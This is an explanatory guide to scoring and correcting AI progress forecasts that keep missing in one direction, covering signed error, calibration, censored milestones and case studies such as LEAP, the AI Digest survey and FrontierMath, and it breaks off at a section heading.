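# How to revise AI forecasts that keep missing in the same direction

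## What it means for an AI forecast to be systematically wrong

An AI forecast is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, or what harm will follow. Any single forecast can miss. A forecaster is systematically wrong when their forecasts keep missing in the same direction, either because AI progresses faster than they expected or because it progresses slower, and their next forecast will probably miss that way too.

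In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of expert predictions run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a test of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reported that the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected scores as high as 94% only around 2030.

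Some of the 62-point gap between 32 and 94 has nothing to do with AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that maintains FrontierMath, fixed errors in 42% of the problems, and scores rose across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five deleted ones in Tiers 1–3, the tiers LEAP had asked about. Todd was forecasting scores on the old version, and the 94% almost certainly comes from the new one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original problems, a record at the time according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and 82% on the corrected ones, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter of benchmark results.

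So the forecast was too low on either version, by at least 18 points on the old one with months of 2026 still to run. LEAP's rules favour the old version. For the panel's first FrontierMath question, the rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) require the institute to commission new runs on the April 2025 version of the test if the problems change.

### Four forms of forecast

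AI forecasts mostly take one of four forms, and a miss looks different in each.

Some forecasts give the probability of an event by a date. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved one of these seven famous problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved another in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the 60% forecast will count as being on the right side of 50%, but its score won't show that the event came more than thirteen years before the deadline.

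Other forecasts give a value at a date, like Todd's 32%, or the LEAP median forecast that generative AI will assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. These are the easiest to score, because the error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

Forecasters also predict when AI will reach a milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any mental work people can do. Debates over "timelines" are about these forecasts, which are hard to score because most of the milestones haven't been reached.

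Some forecasts extend a trend by multiplying the latest figure by the recent growth rate, and either number can be wrong. Many of the 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest, a website on AI progress, used this method to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* traces the miss to two errors. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the right figure was about $6.4 billion. Respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even with the right starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

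### Signed error, bias, noise and calibration

The signed error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old FrontierMath and Todd's forecast was 32%, so Todd's error is +18 points. A positive error means that AI progressed faster than forecast. For dates, the sign has to be flipped to keep that meaning. If someone expects a milestone in 2030 and it arrives in 2028, subtraction gives −2, so the error is written as +2 years. For a yes-or-no event, the outcome counts as 100 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 60% forecast of something that happens has an error of +40 points.

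Bias is the part of the error that has the same direction on average across many forecasts. Noise is the part that varies from forecast to forecast with no consistent direction. The invented record below is for a forecaster who predicted scores, in per cent, on six AI benchmarks.

| Invented benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Error minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | +10 | +4 |
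| B | 55 | 49 | −6 | −12 |
| C | 30 | 37 | +7 | +1 |
| D | 20 | 36 | +16 | +10 |
| E | 62 | 65 | +3 | −3 |
| F | 48 | 54 | +6 | 0 |

The six invented errors add up to +36, so the average is +6, which is the best estimate of the forecaster's bias. The last column is the noise. If the forecaster had added six points to every forecast, D would still have been ten points too low, and B, which was already too high, would have been further off. Correcting a bias helps on average but can make individual forecasts worse. With only six forecasts, a true bias close to zero or close to +12 could also easily have produced this record.

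Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of twenty events and fourteen of them happen. The forecaster is well calibrated, and the six events that didn't happen don't count against them. An unbiased forecaster, whose errors average out to zero, may still be badly calibrated because the ranges they state are far too narrow.

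A well-calibrated forecaster expects to be surprised and can say how often. For many questions, LEAP asks each panellist for three numbers: one that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, a middle one, and one that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Over twelve such questions, a perfectly calibrated panellist should see about three outcomes above the top number and about three below the bottom one. If no outcomes fall outside the ranges, the ranges were too wide. Six outcomes showing faster progress than the ranges allowed for and none showing slower would be a reason to suspect bias, while three of each would not.

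This is also why one large miss is not bias. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs (88% against 80.9%), and much too pessimistic about Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions (62% against 82%). Someone who looked at only one of these two misses would conclude that respondents consistently overrate or underrate AI, depending on which one they picked. Epoch AI attributes the Cybench miss partly to something specific to that test: many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on it.

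Todd's case is less clear. Of the five formal forecasts that Todd scored, three fell inside the stated range and two missed, both because AI progressed faster than forecast. Two unrelated misses will share a direction half the time by luck, so the main reason to suspect bias is that so many other forecasters missed on the same side.

### The most likely year and the middle year

Misses in dates can be confusing for another reason, which is that a forecaster can summarize an uncertain date with either the median, the date with even odds on either side, or the mode, the single most likely date. For AI milestones the two can differ by years, because a milestone can't arrive before today but can take much longer than expected.

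Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over later years. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will come later. The median falls in 2030, because the probabilities through the end of 2029 add up to only 47%.

Something similar happened with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI development that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The year in the title was the authors' mode. Their medians for AGI were later, 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. When the group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported a dramatic retreat. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

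The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had all compared the old mode, 2027, with dates that the new model produced with median settings, and the *Post* had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. Some coverage implied that the group had once been confident of 2027, which it never was. All four papers also mistook Lifland's later dates for Kokotajlo's, because the model's website showed Lifland's settings by default. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a revision of between two and three years towards slower progress. Counting from 2027 overstates that revision by a year. The group acknowledged that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so it was partly responsible for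 the confusion. It has since updated its dates again.

The AI Futures Project warns that the date its model gives at "median settings", with every input at its median value, sometimes differs significantly from the median of all the model's simulated futures. For example, if a project has two consecutive stages, and each has even odds of taking less than two years but could take ten, the median time for the whole project is usually more than four years.

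Someone checking a track record can go wrong by treating a mode as a median. The invented forecaster above would look too early four times out of five, even if every one of those percentages were exactly right. A reader who averaged the errors in such headline years would find them much too early, and would "correct" a bias that isn't there.

### Why AI is an awkward case

People who forecast AI get much less feedback than weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, hundreds of times a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, included questions on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Three years later, *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* had only 38 settled near-term questions across all those subjects. Both groups it compared, subject experts and superforecasters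 (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), had underestimated AI progress. LEAP began only in June 2025, and many of its questions run to 2030 or 2040.

The outcomes of settled questions are also correlated, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI suggests that a single underlying capability may explain this. One good new model can raise the top scores in mathematics, coding and computer use in the same week. A forecaster who was too low on all three may have made a single mistake, so the three misses are weaker evidence of a systematic error than they seem.

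Benchmarks also have a maximum score, which can hide forecasting errors. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* counts the test as saturated. Past that point the test can no longer register progress, so errors shrink even if forecasters haven't become more skilled. Todd's other FrontierMath forecast was 97% in 2030. Because scores stop at 100%, its signed error can't exceed +3 points, although AI reached 94% more than three years ahead of it. Measuring the error in points will make the forecast look excellent, even though its timing was badly off.

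The forecasts people care about most can't be scored yet. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, but that forecast has no date by which it can be checked. LEAP partly avoids this problem for general progress by describing a slow, a moderate and a rapid future and asking what share of its panellists will pick each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would pick the rapid future. These forecasts can be scored, but only against a vote by the same sort of people who made them, so the vote will reflect any blind spot they share in 2030.

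Revising forecasts under these conditions involves several steps that have to be done in order. The first is to record every old forecast with its outcome, including the accurate ones. The next is to test whether the errors lean one way and, if they do, to look for the cause, which determines what form the correction should take. The remaining steps are to choose the size of the correction, combine the result with other people's forecasts, and decide how soon to revise again.

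## Keeping a fair record of past forecasts

*Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* observes that people remember and report their successes more readily than their failures. A track record rebuilt from memory will therefore be biased toward successes. To avoid this, the forecaster lists every forecast they made in a chosen period before looking at any outcomes, including the forgettable ones and those still open. If the list is too long, they can shorten it with a mechanical rule, such as keeping only forecasts in published reports, but they should not pick entries by hand.

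### What each entry needs

Each entry needs the date of the forecast and the figures the forecaster had on that date. When the AI Digest survey opened, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified was 55.0%. OpenAI's o3 model then raised it to 71.7%, and the survey updated its reference figures several weeks after launch. According to Epoch AI, some respondents were still reasoning from 55%. Something similar happened in 2026 with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on April 20 with a baseline of 1.5 hours at 80% success. METR updated its benchmark on May 8, before the survey closed. Without dates, a reader can't tell which forecasters had seen the new figure.

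The exact wording of a question can change the forecast. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers were asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, and their median answer was 10 years. When asked for the probability of that happening within 10 years, respondents gave a median of 27.5% (Levermore, 2023, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*). A record that mixes the two formats can show a bias that comes from how the questions were asked.

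The entry should also record the full distribution, meaning the probability the forecaster gave to each year or range of values. A median alone is not enough to score a forecast that is still open.

The last entry for each forecast is the outcome, with its source and the date someone looked it up. The question is settled by its original wording, even if people have since thought of a better one. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, and the median answer was 40%. OpenAI then dropped the category, so the question settled as "not applicable". Such a question stays on the list, marked void. Reported outcomes can also change. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the 2025 result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and later corrected it to 72.6%.

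### Choosing a unit for the error

Errors in percentage points, dollars and years can't go into one average. For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as revenue or time horizons, the most useful unit is the doubling:

error in doublings = log₂(outcome ÷ forecast)

Measured in doublings, an outcome twice the forecast is a miss of +1 and an outcome half the forecast is a miss of −1. The AI Digest revenue forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, a miss of +0.93 doublings.

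*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that errors in raw case counts penalize a growth rate that is too high more than one that is too low by the same amount. Revenue forecasts have the same problem. Suppose revenue of $10 billion triples to $30 billion. A forecast that it would double misses by $10 billion, and a forecast of 4.5-fold growth misses by $15 billion, although both were off by a factor of 1.5. Measured in doublings, the errors (actual minus forecast) are +0.58 and −0.58. Dividing by the number of years gives the error in the annual growth rate, provided the starting figure was right.

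The choice of unit can change which forecasters look most accurate. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a log scale, the ranking of the models changed. So the forecaster should pick the unit before calculating any errors.

Doublings don't work for benchmark scores, because a score of 60% can't double. Log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), do the job better.

| Rise in score | Points | Doublings | Log odds |
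|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | +2 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | +10 | +1.00 | +0.81 |
| 50% to 69% | +19 | +0.46 | +0.80 |
| 96% to 98% | +2 | +0.03 | +0.71 |

If log odds are the right scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. The argument for using log odds is that scores tend to follow an S-curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as depending on the gap between an AI model's capability and the test's difficulty. Scores rise slowly while the test is much too hard, climb quickly in the middle and flatten out near the top. On such a curve, equal steps in capability are equal steps in log odds. This approach assumes that a single number can capture capability, which the paper acknowledges is false. Very low scores are also noisy. On a 300-question test, going from 2% to 4% takes only six more right answers, so a few lucky guesses can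 look like a large gain.

Real misses compare differently in percentage points and in log odds. The AI Digest median was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld (60% against 72.6%) and 7.1 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified (88% against 80.9%). In log odds those errors are +0.57 and −0.55, nearly the same size. The invented benchmarks A to F all have scores between 20% and 65%, where the choice of scale matters much less, and their six errors keep the same order in either unit.

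Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, avoids this by moving them slightly inward. It leaves open-ended ratings, such as chatbots' Elo scores, unchanged.

Measuring errors in months early or late works well for milestones and for benchmarks that have hit their maximum. Months can also be a common unit for growing quantities. The AI Digest's starting figure and median forecast implied growth of 1.77 doublings a year, so an error of +0.93 doublings means revenue was about six months ahead of the forecast path. This conversion uses the forecaster's own growth rate, so the record should include that rate.

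### The trap of early settlement

A milestone forecast proves too slow as soon as the milestone arrives early, but it can't prove too fast until the forecast date has passed. An early tally of misses therefore overrepresents forecasts that were too slow.

Suppose a forecaster gave each of 20 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by now, and three have arrived. All three came well before their median dates. The other 17 are still open, so if we count only the settled cases, every forecast we count looks too slow.

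Twenty milestones at 10% each imply two arrivals by now, so three is close to what the forecaster expected. If the 10% forecasts were right and the milestones are independent, the chance of three or more arrivals is one minus the chances of none, one and two (1 − 0.122 − 0.270 − 0.285), or about 32%. The average signed error is also small. The three arrivals have errors of +90 points each, and the 17 others, counted as "not yet", have errors of −10, so the average is +5. Counting only the settled cases would give +90.

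In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each one. At every check before the last deadline, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low. Lehmann then examined 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 35 had settled before a deadline that was still in the future, yet including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion should be worse in AI records, where a much larger share of questions have distant deadlines.

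Counting only settled questions can make forecasters look as if they expect events too late. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) found that seven of 41 questions about when something would happen in AI had settled, six of them earlier than the median forecast. Across all 41, however, fewer questions had settled than forecasters expected. They had given 11 of the questions at least a 25% chance of settling by then, which implied at least 5.75 settlements, but only four had happened. Dillon put little weight on this reversal because there were so few questions.

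One remedy is to drop every forecast whose deadline hasn't passed, including those that settled early. This is simple, and Lehmann shows that it works, but it would discard most predictions about AI. Lehmann prefers to collect each forecast's whole probability distribution over time, so that every forecast includes a prediction about today.

### Scoring questions that are still open

Statisticians have long dealt with this in survival analysis, the study of how long things take to happen. When a medical trial ends, some patients are still alive, and the researchers know only that they survived at least that long. Statisticians call such incomplete observations censored data. An AI milestone that hasn't arrived is censored in the same way.

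Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, set out a general method. The scorer cuts the forecast off at today's date, keeps the probabilities up to that point, and lumps everything later into one outcome, "not yet". Then the scorer applies an ordinary scoring rule to what has happened so far. With the logarithmic score, where higher is better, the formulas are:

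- if the milestone arrived at time t: log f(t), where f(t) is the probability density the forecaster gave to that time;
- if it hasn't arrived: log(1 − F(today)), where F(today) is the probability the forecaster gave to its arriving by today.

With forecasts by calendar year, f(t) is the probability given to year t. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this score is proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Several other popular scores for censored data are not proper.

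If a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 15% chance in 2028, they leave a 65% chance that it won't arrive by the end of 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, their log score is ln 0.65 = −0.43. A bolder forecaster who gave the two years 50% and 30% left only 20% for that outcome and scores ln 0.20 = −1.61. The bolder forecaster already has a worse score for expecting the milestone too soon, although the question is still open.

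The same rule applies to the example of the 20 invented milestones, three of which have arrived. Four forecasters each gave every milestone the same chance of arriving by now, and the table shows each forecaster's total score.

| Chance given to each milestone | Score on the 3 arrivals only | Score on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6.9 | −8.7 |
| 15% | −5.7 | −8.5 |
| 50% | −2.1 | −13.9 |
| 90% | −0.3 | −39.5 |

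If only the developments that arrived are scored, the forecaster who gave the highest probability does best, and a forecast of 100% would have scored even better. Across all 20 developments, the best forecast is 15%, the share that arrived, but it scores only a quarter of a point better than 10%.

The method requires a cutoff date that doesn't depend on when milestones arrive. Someone who audits their forecasts because a startling model came out last week violates this requirement, because they have chosen a time when arrivals are unusually common. Setting audit dates in advance avoids the problem.

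Old forecasts often give only a median, so the scorer has to assume a shape for the distribution. Lehmann mentions a constant yearly chance of reaching the milestone as one option. With a median of ten years, that implies a 19% chance within three years. This is probably too high for a hard AI milestone that depends on several earlier advances, so entries scored this way need a flag.

Scoring forecasts that people update also requires a rule for questions that settle early. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can settle early only as a yes. If the site averaged scores only over the days before settlement, a forecaster could game the score by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the figure later. Metaculus therefore averages over the question's whole planned life and enters zero for the days after an early settlement.

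### Other distortions

Even a complete record reflects the choices of whoever wrote the questions. Question writers prefer measures that are about to move, because flat ones make boring questions, so a forecaster who expects steady average progress will look too slow. The result also depends on the mix of subjects. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 settled questions and found no overall bias, but the forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and numbers of publications. Prieto also had to reverse questions on which a lower number meant faster progress, a step that is easy to forget.

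The benchmark ceilings that hide forecast errors are often below 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted growth curves to benchmark scores and estimated ceilings of 94% for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It treats any benchmark with scores above 90% as unable to tell the best models apart. Log odds don't help here because they assume a maximum of 100%, so a score of 93% still appears to have seven points left to gain. Once scores get this high, it is better to record the date they crossed a fixed score, such as 80%.

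Some questions are never properly settled. Someone who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions told Dillon that up to 40 overdue ones would be settled within weeks, but 18 months later none had been. If the overdue questions are mostly about things that didn't happen, leaving them out makes forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of progress.

*Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* suggests that people near the bottom of a ranking may prefer to stop forecasting, which improves the group's average even if nobody has learned anything. Their forecasts up to the day they left should stay in the record. People also choose which questions to answer, so comparisons between forecasters should use only the questions that all of them answered. Even then, rankings based on small sets of questions are unreliable. The essay's author ranked anywhere from the top 0.1% to around the 60th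 percentile, depending on the set.

### Scoring the 2016 expert survey

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to winning at poker. Levermore scored the answers in February 2023. He judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones, while the forecasts implied about nine by then.

Levermore scored the experts' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and a constant 50% earns 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29). This suggests their forecasts were not consistently too early or too late.

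But small decisions changed the scores. Levermore first gave the experts 0.19, then 0.21 after he changed his mind about two milestones, on StarCraft and on explaining moves in a game. He had also ruled that AI couldn't yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks. When a reader disagreed, Levermore calculated that under the opposite ruling the experts would stay at 0.21, while the slower version would score 0.28 and the faster version 0.27. His ruling on that one milestone therefore determined whether the slower or the faster version did worse.

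Levermore's rounding rule lowers the number of milestones the experts appear to have predicted. If the median expert forecast gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted it as 10% at the cut-off of five and a half years. Applied to all 32 milestones, this rule implies only 6.8 arrivals, compared with his rough estimate of about nine without rounding. Ten milestones actually arrived, so the experts look too slow with rounding and about right without it.

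The survey asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore counted only what labs had publicly achieved, and nobody seems to have tried very hard to build a champion-level player of the mobile game Angry Birds. Applying the survey's definition strictly would probably count more tasks as having arrived, which would also make the forecasts look slower.

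In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored the same survey by comparing each median date with the year the milestone was reached. He counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later, and saw no consistent bias. Counting only the milestones AI had reached by then, the dates in his table give six early and three late, which suggests that the experts expected progress to be too slow. The nine forecasts with medians up to 2022 show the opposite pattern: none came early, one was on time, three came late and five were still outstanding. This count avoids the bias of including early arrivals before the other forecasts come due, but it covers only the milestones the experts thought easiest. Another 15 medians fell in 2026, so a fair count of them is only now becoming possible.

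Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and by Alexander's count nine milestones then came early and none late. The lack of late milestones is worthless as evidence, because every median in the new survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet have been late. The nine early ones are better evidence. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon, and even if they had given all 32 milestones a 10% chance, only about three should have come that early.

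## What settled forecasts of AI progress show

So far, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. They have overestimated public concern about AI and some measures of research activity, and they were right to expect little effect on GDP and jobs by now. This evidence comes from a handful of forecasting records. Most include ten or fewer settled questions about AI, and several cover the same events.

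### Benchmark scores

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted the best AI score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022. The error was +1.94 in log odds, more than three times the AI Digest survey's error on OSWorld.

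Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023 and came much closer. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. These results are on either side of the median, so they give no hint of bias. The superforecasters, working through a company called Hypermind, again underestimated progress by the widest margin. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ranks Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated.

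The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, between the two deadlines. Its 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
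|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances of progress at least as fast as what happened, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were well short of that. Four outcomes are a small sample, though, and the olympiad result should count for less than the other three, because that question would still be open and unscored if no AI had reached gold by mid-2025.

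The same participants greatly overestimated green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. A general tendency to underestimate new technology would not produce both results.

By 2025 the standard test was FrontierMath, and two surveys asked respondents to predict the best score at the end of that year. The actual best score was 40.7%.

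| Forecasters | Median forecast | Error in points | Error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | 40% | +0.7 | +0.03 |
| LEAP experts | 31% | +9.7 | +0.42 |
| LEAP's sample of the public | 27% | +13.7 | +0.62 |

The AI Digest respondents came closest even though many of them forecast months before the LEAP panel. This was partly luck, because two opposite errors nearly cancelled. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the outcome before OpenAI released o3 and about 10% above it afterwards. The two surveys also gave people different starting points. AI Digest respondents saw OpenAI's own measurement of about 24% for o3, while LEAP panellists saw 19%, the best result in Epoch AI's tests.

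The LEAP experts' miss was also within their stated uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert put a 25% chance on a score below 23.3% and a 25% chance on one above 41.3%. The outcome fell just inside that range, but above the public's range of 20% to 35%.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast may have been better than Todd thinks. Todd describes the 32% as a forecast for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked only about 2025, 2027 and 2030. Todd also recalls being more bullish than most of the panel. The median expert expected 31% for 2025 and 55% for 2027, so 32% would have been slightly bullish for 2025 but very cautious for 2026. If the forecast was for the end of 2025, the error is about +9 points, compared with +18 if it was for 2026.

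LEAP's later FrontierMath forecasts haven't been settled yet, and the result may depend on which version of the test counts. The experts' median forecasts of 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030 are far below the 94% that AI reached in September 2026, but that score almost certainly comes from the corrected test. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the original problems. If most of those errors caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would get only about 60% on the original test. The 2030 forecast could then turn out too high under LEAP's rules, even though AI solved almost all of the corrected test four years before the deadline.

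The largest recent miss is on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. In a survey from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. That is 39 points above the experts' 14% forecast for 2026, an error of +1.94 in log odds, the same as the miss on MATH in 2022.

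However, this test is a poor measure because the hard set had only 15 problems at the time, according to a note below the institute's article. Each of the four leading models had solved one of them, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the jump from 7% to 33% came from four more right answers.

LEAP panellists also forecast METR's time horizon. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected 1.18 doublings from a baseline of 1.5 hours by December, and the measured horizon had risen by 1.05 doublings by May 8. Todd had forecast 6 hours and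 considered that on track in October. If Todd is right, the experts' forecast will be about 0.8 doublings too low.

The LiveCodeBench Pro and time-horizon forecasts are for the best result by a date that hasn't yet passed. Because the best result can only rise, these forecasts can prove too low before the deadline but can't prove too high. Counting them as misses now therefore skews the record towards underestimation, just as counting early arrivals does for milestones. The FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2025 are better evidence because their deadline has passed, and they missed by much less.

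The AI Digest survey offers the fairest set of benchmark questions, because all five resolved on the same day regardless of the scores. Its respondents slightly underestimated progress overall. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which human experts score 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. On the other four benchmarks, the errors in log odds (positive when the score exceeded the forecast) were +1.03 for Cybench, +0.57 for OSWorld, +0.03 for FrontierMath and −0.55 for SWE-Bench Verified, an average of +0.27.

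SWE-Bench Verified is the clearest case of a benchmark forecast that was too high. The median forecast was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. Some respondents had argued that AI companies compete hard on this test. Others pointed out that scores usually climb fast once they start rising, and they forecast something close to the maximum. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible and is slightly puzzled that the best score wasn't higher. In its own runs, 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model, so even a single system that solved all of those would have scored a point below the median forecast. Epoch AI advises forecasters as a group not to revise much because of this miss.

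Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-Bench Verified. As a group, the respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been.

### Mathematical breakthroughs and company risk ratings

The worst misses on record are in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median forecast for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, according to Todd. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, but that result isn't formally validated yet. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter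 Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

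The researchers' median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late. We can't tell from the median alone how surprised they should be, because some of them must have given an early solution a small chance. If the median researcher expected the same chance every year, a median of 2054 implies about 2.3% a year, or roughly 4% in total by November 2026.

LEAP's experts did much better on a similar question in 2025, giving a median probability of 60% by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs, which he did in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, dismissed his prediction as "pure fantasy".

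One milestone arriving much earlier than forecast isn't enough to show that researchers' dates are generally too late. That would require scoring the other milestones in the December 2024 survey too, including those that haven't arrived. Two older surveys of researchers had different results. The 2016 forecasts showed no clear bias toward early or late dates, while too many of the milestones in the 2022 survey arrived early.

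The AI Digest survey also had questions about OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy. Both happened. OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which respondents had given only a 30% chance. The three errors are +40, +35 and +70 points. These were partly forecasts of a company's decisions, since OpenAI writes and applies the criteria. Epoch AI thinks the largest miss happened mainly because respondents underestimated how much a language model could help a non-expert with biology.

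### Bolder forecasts: *AI 2027* and company leaders

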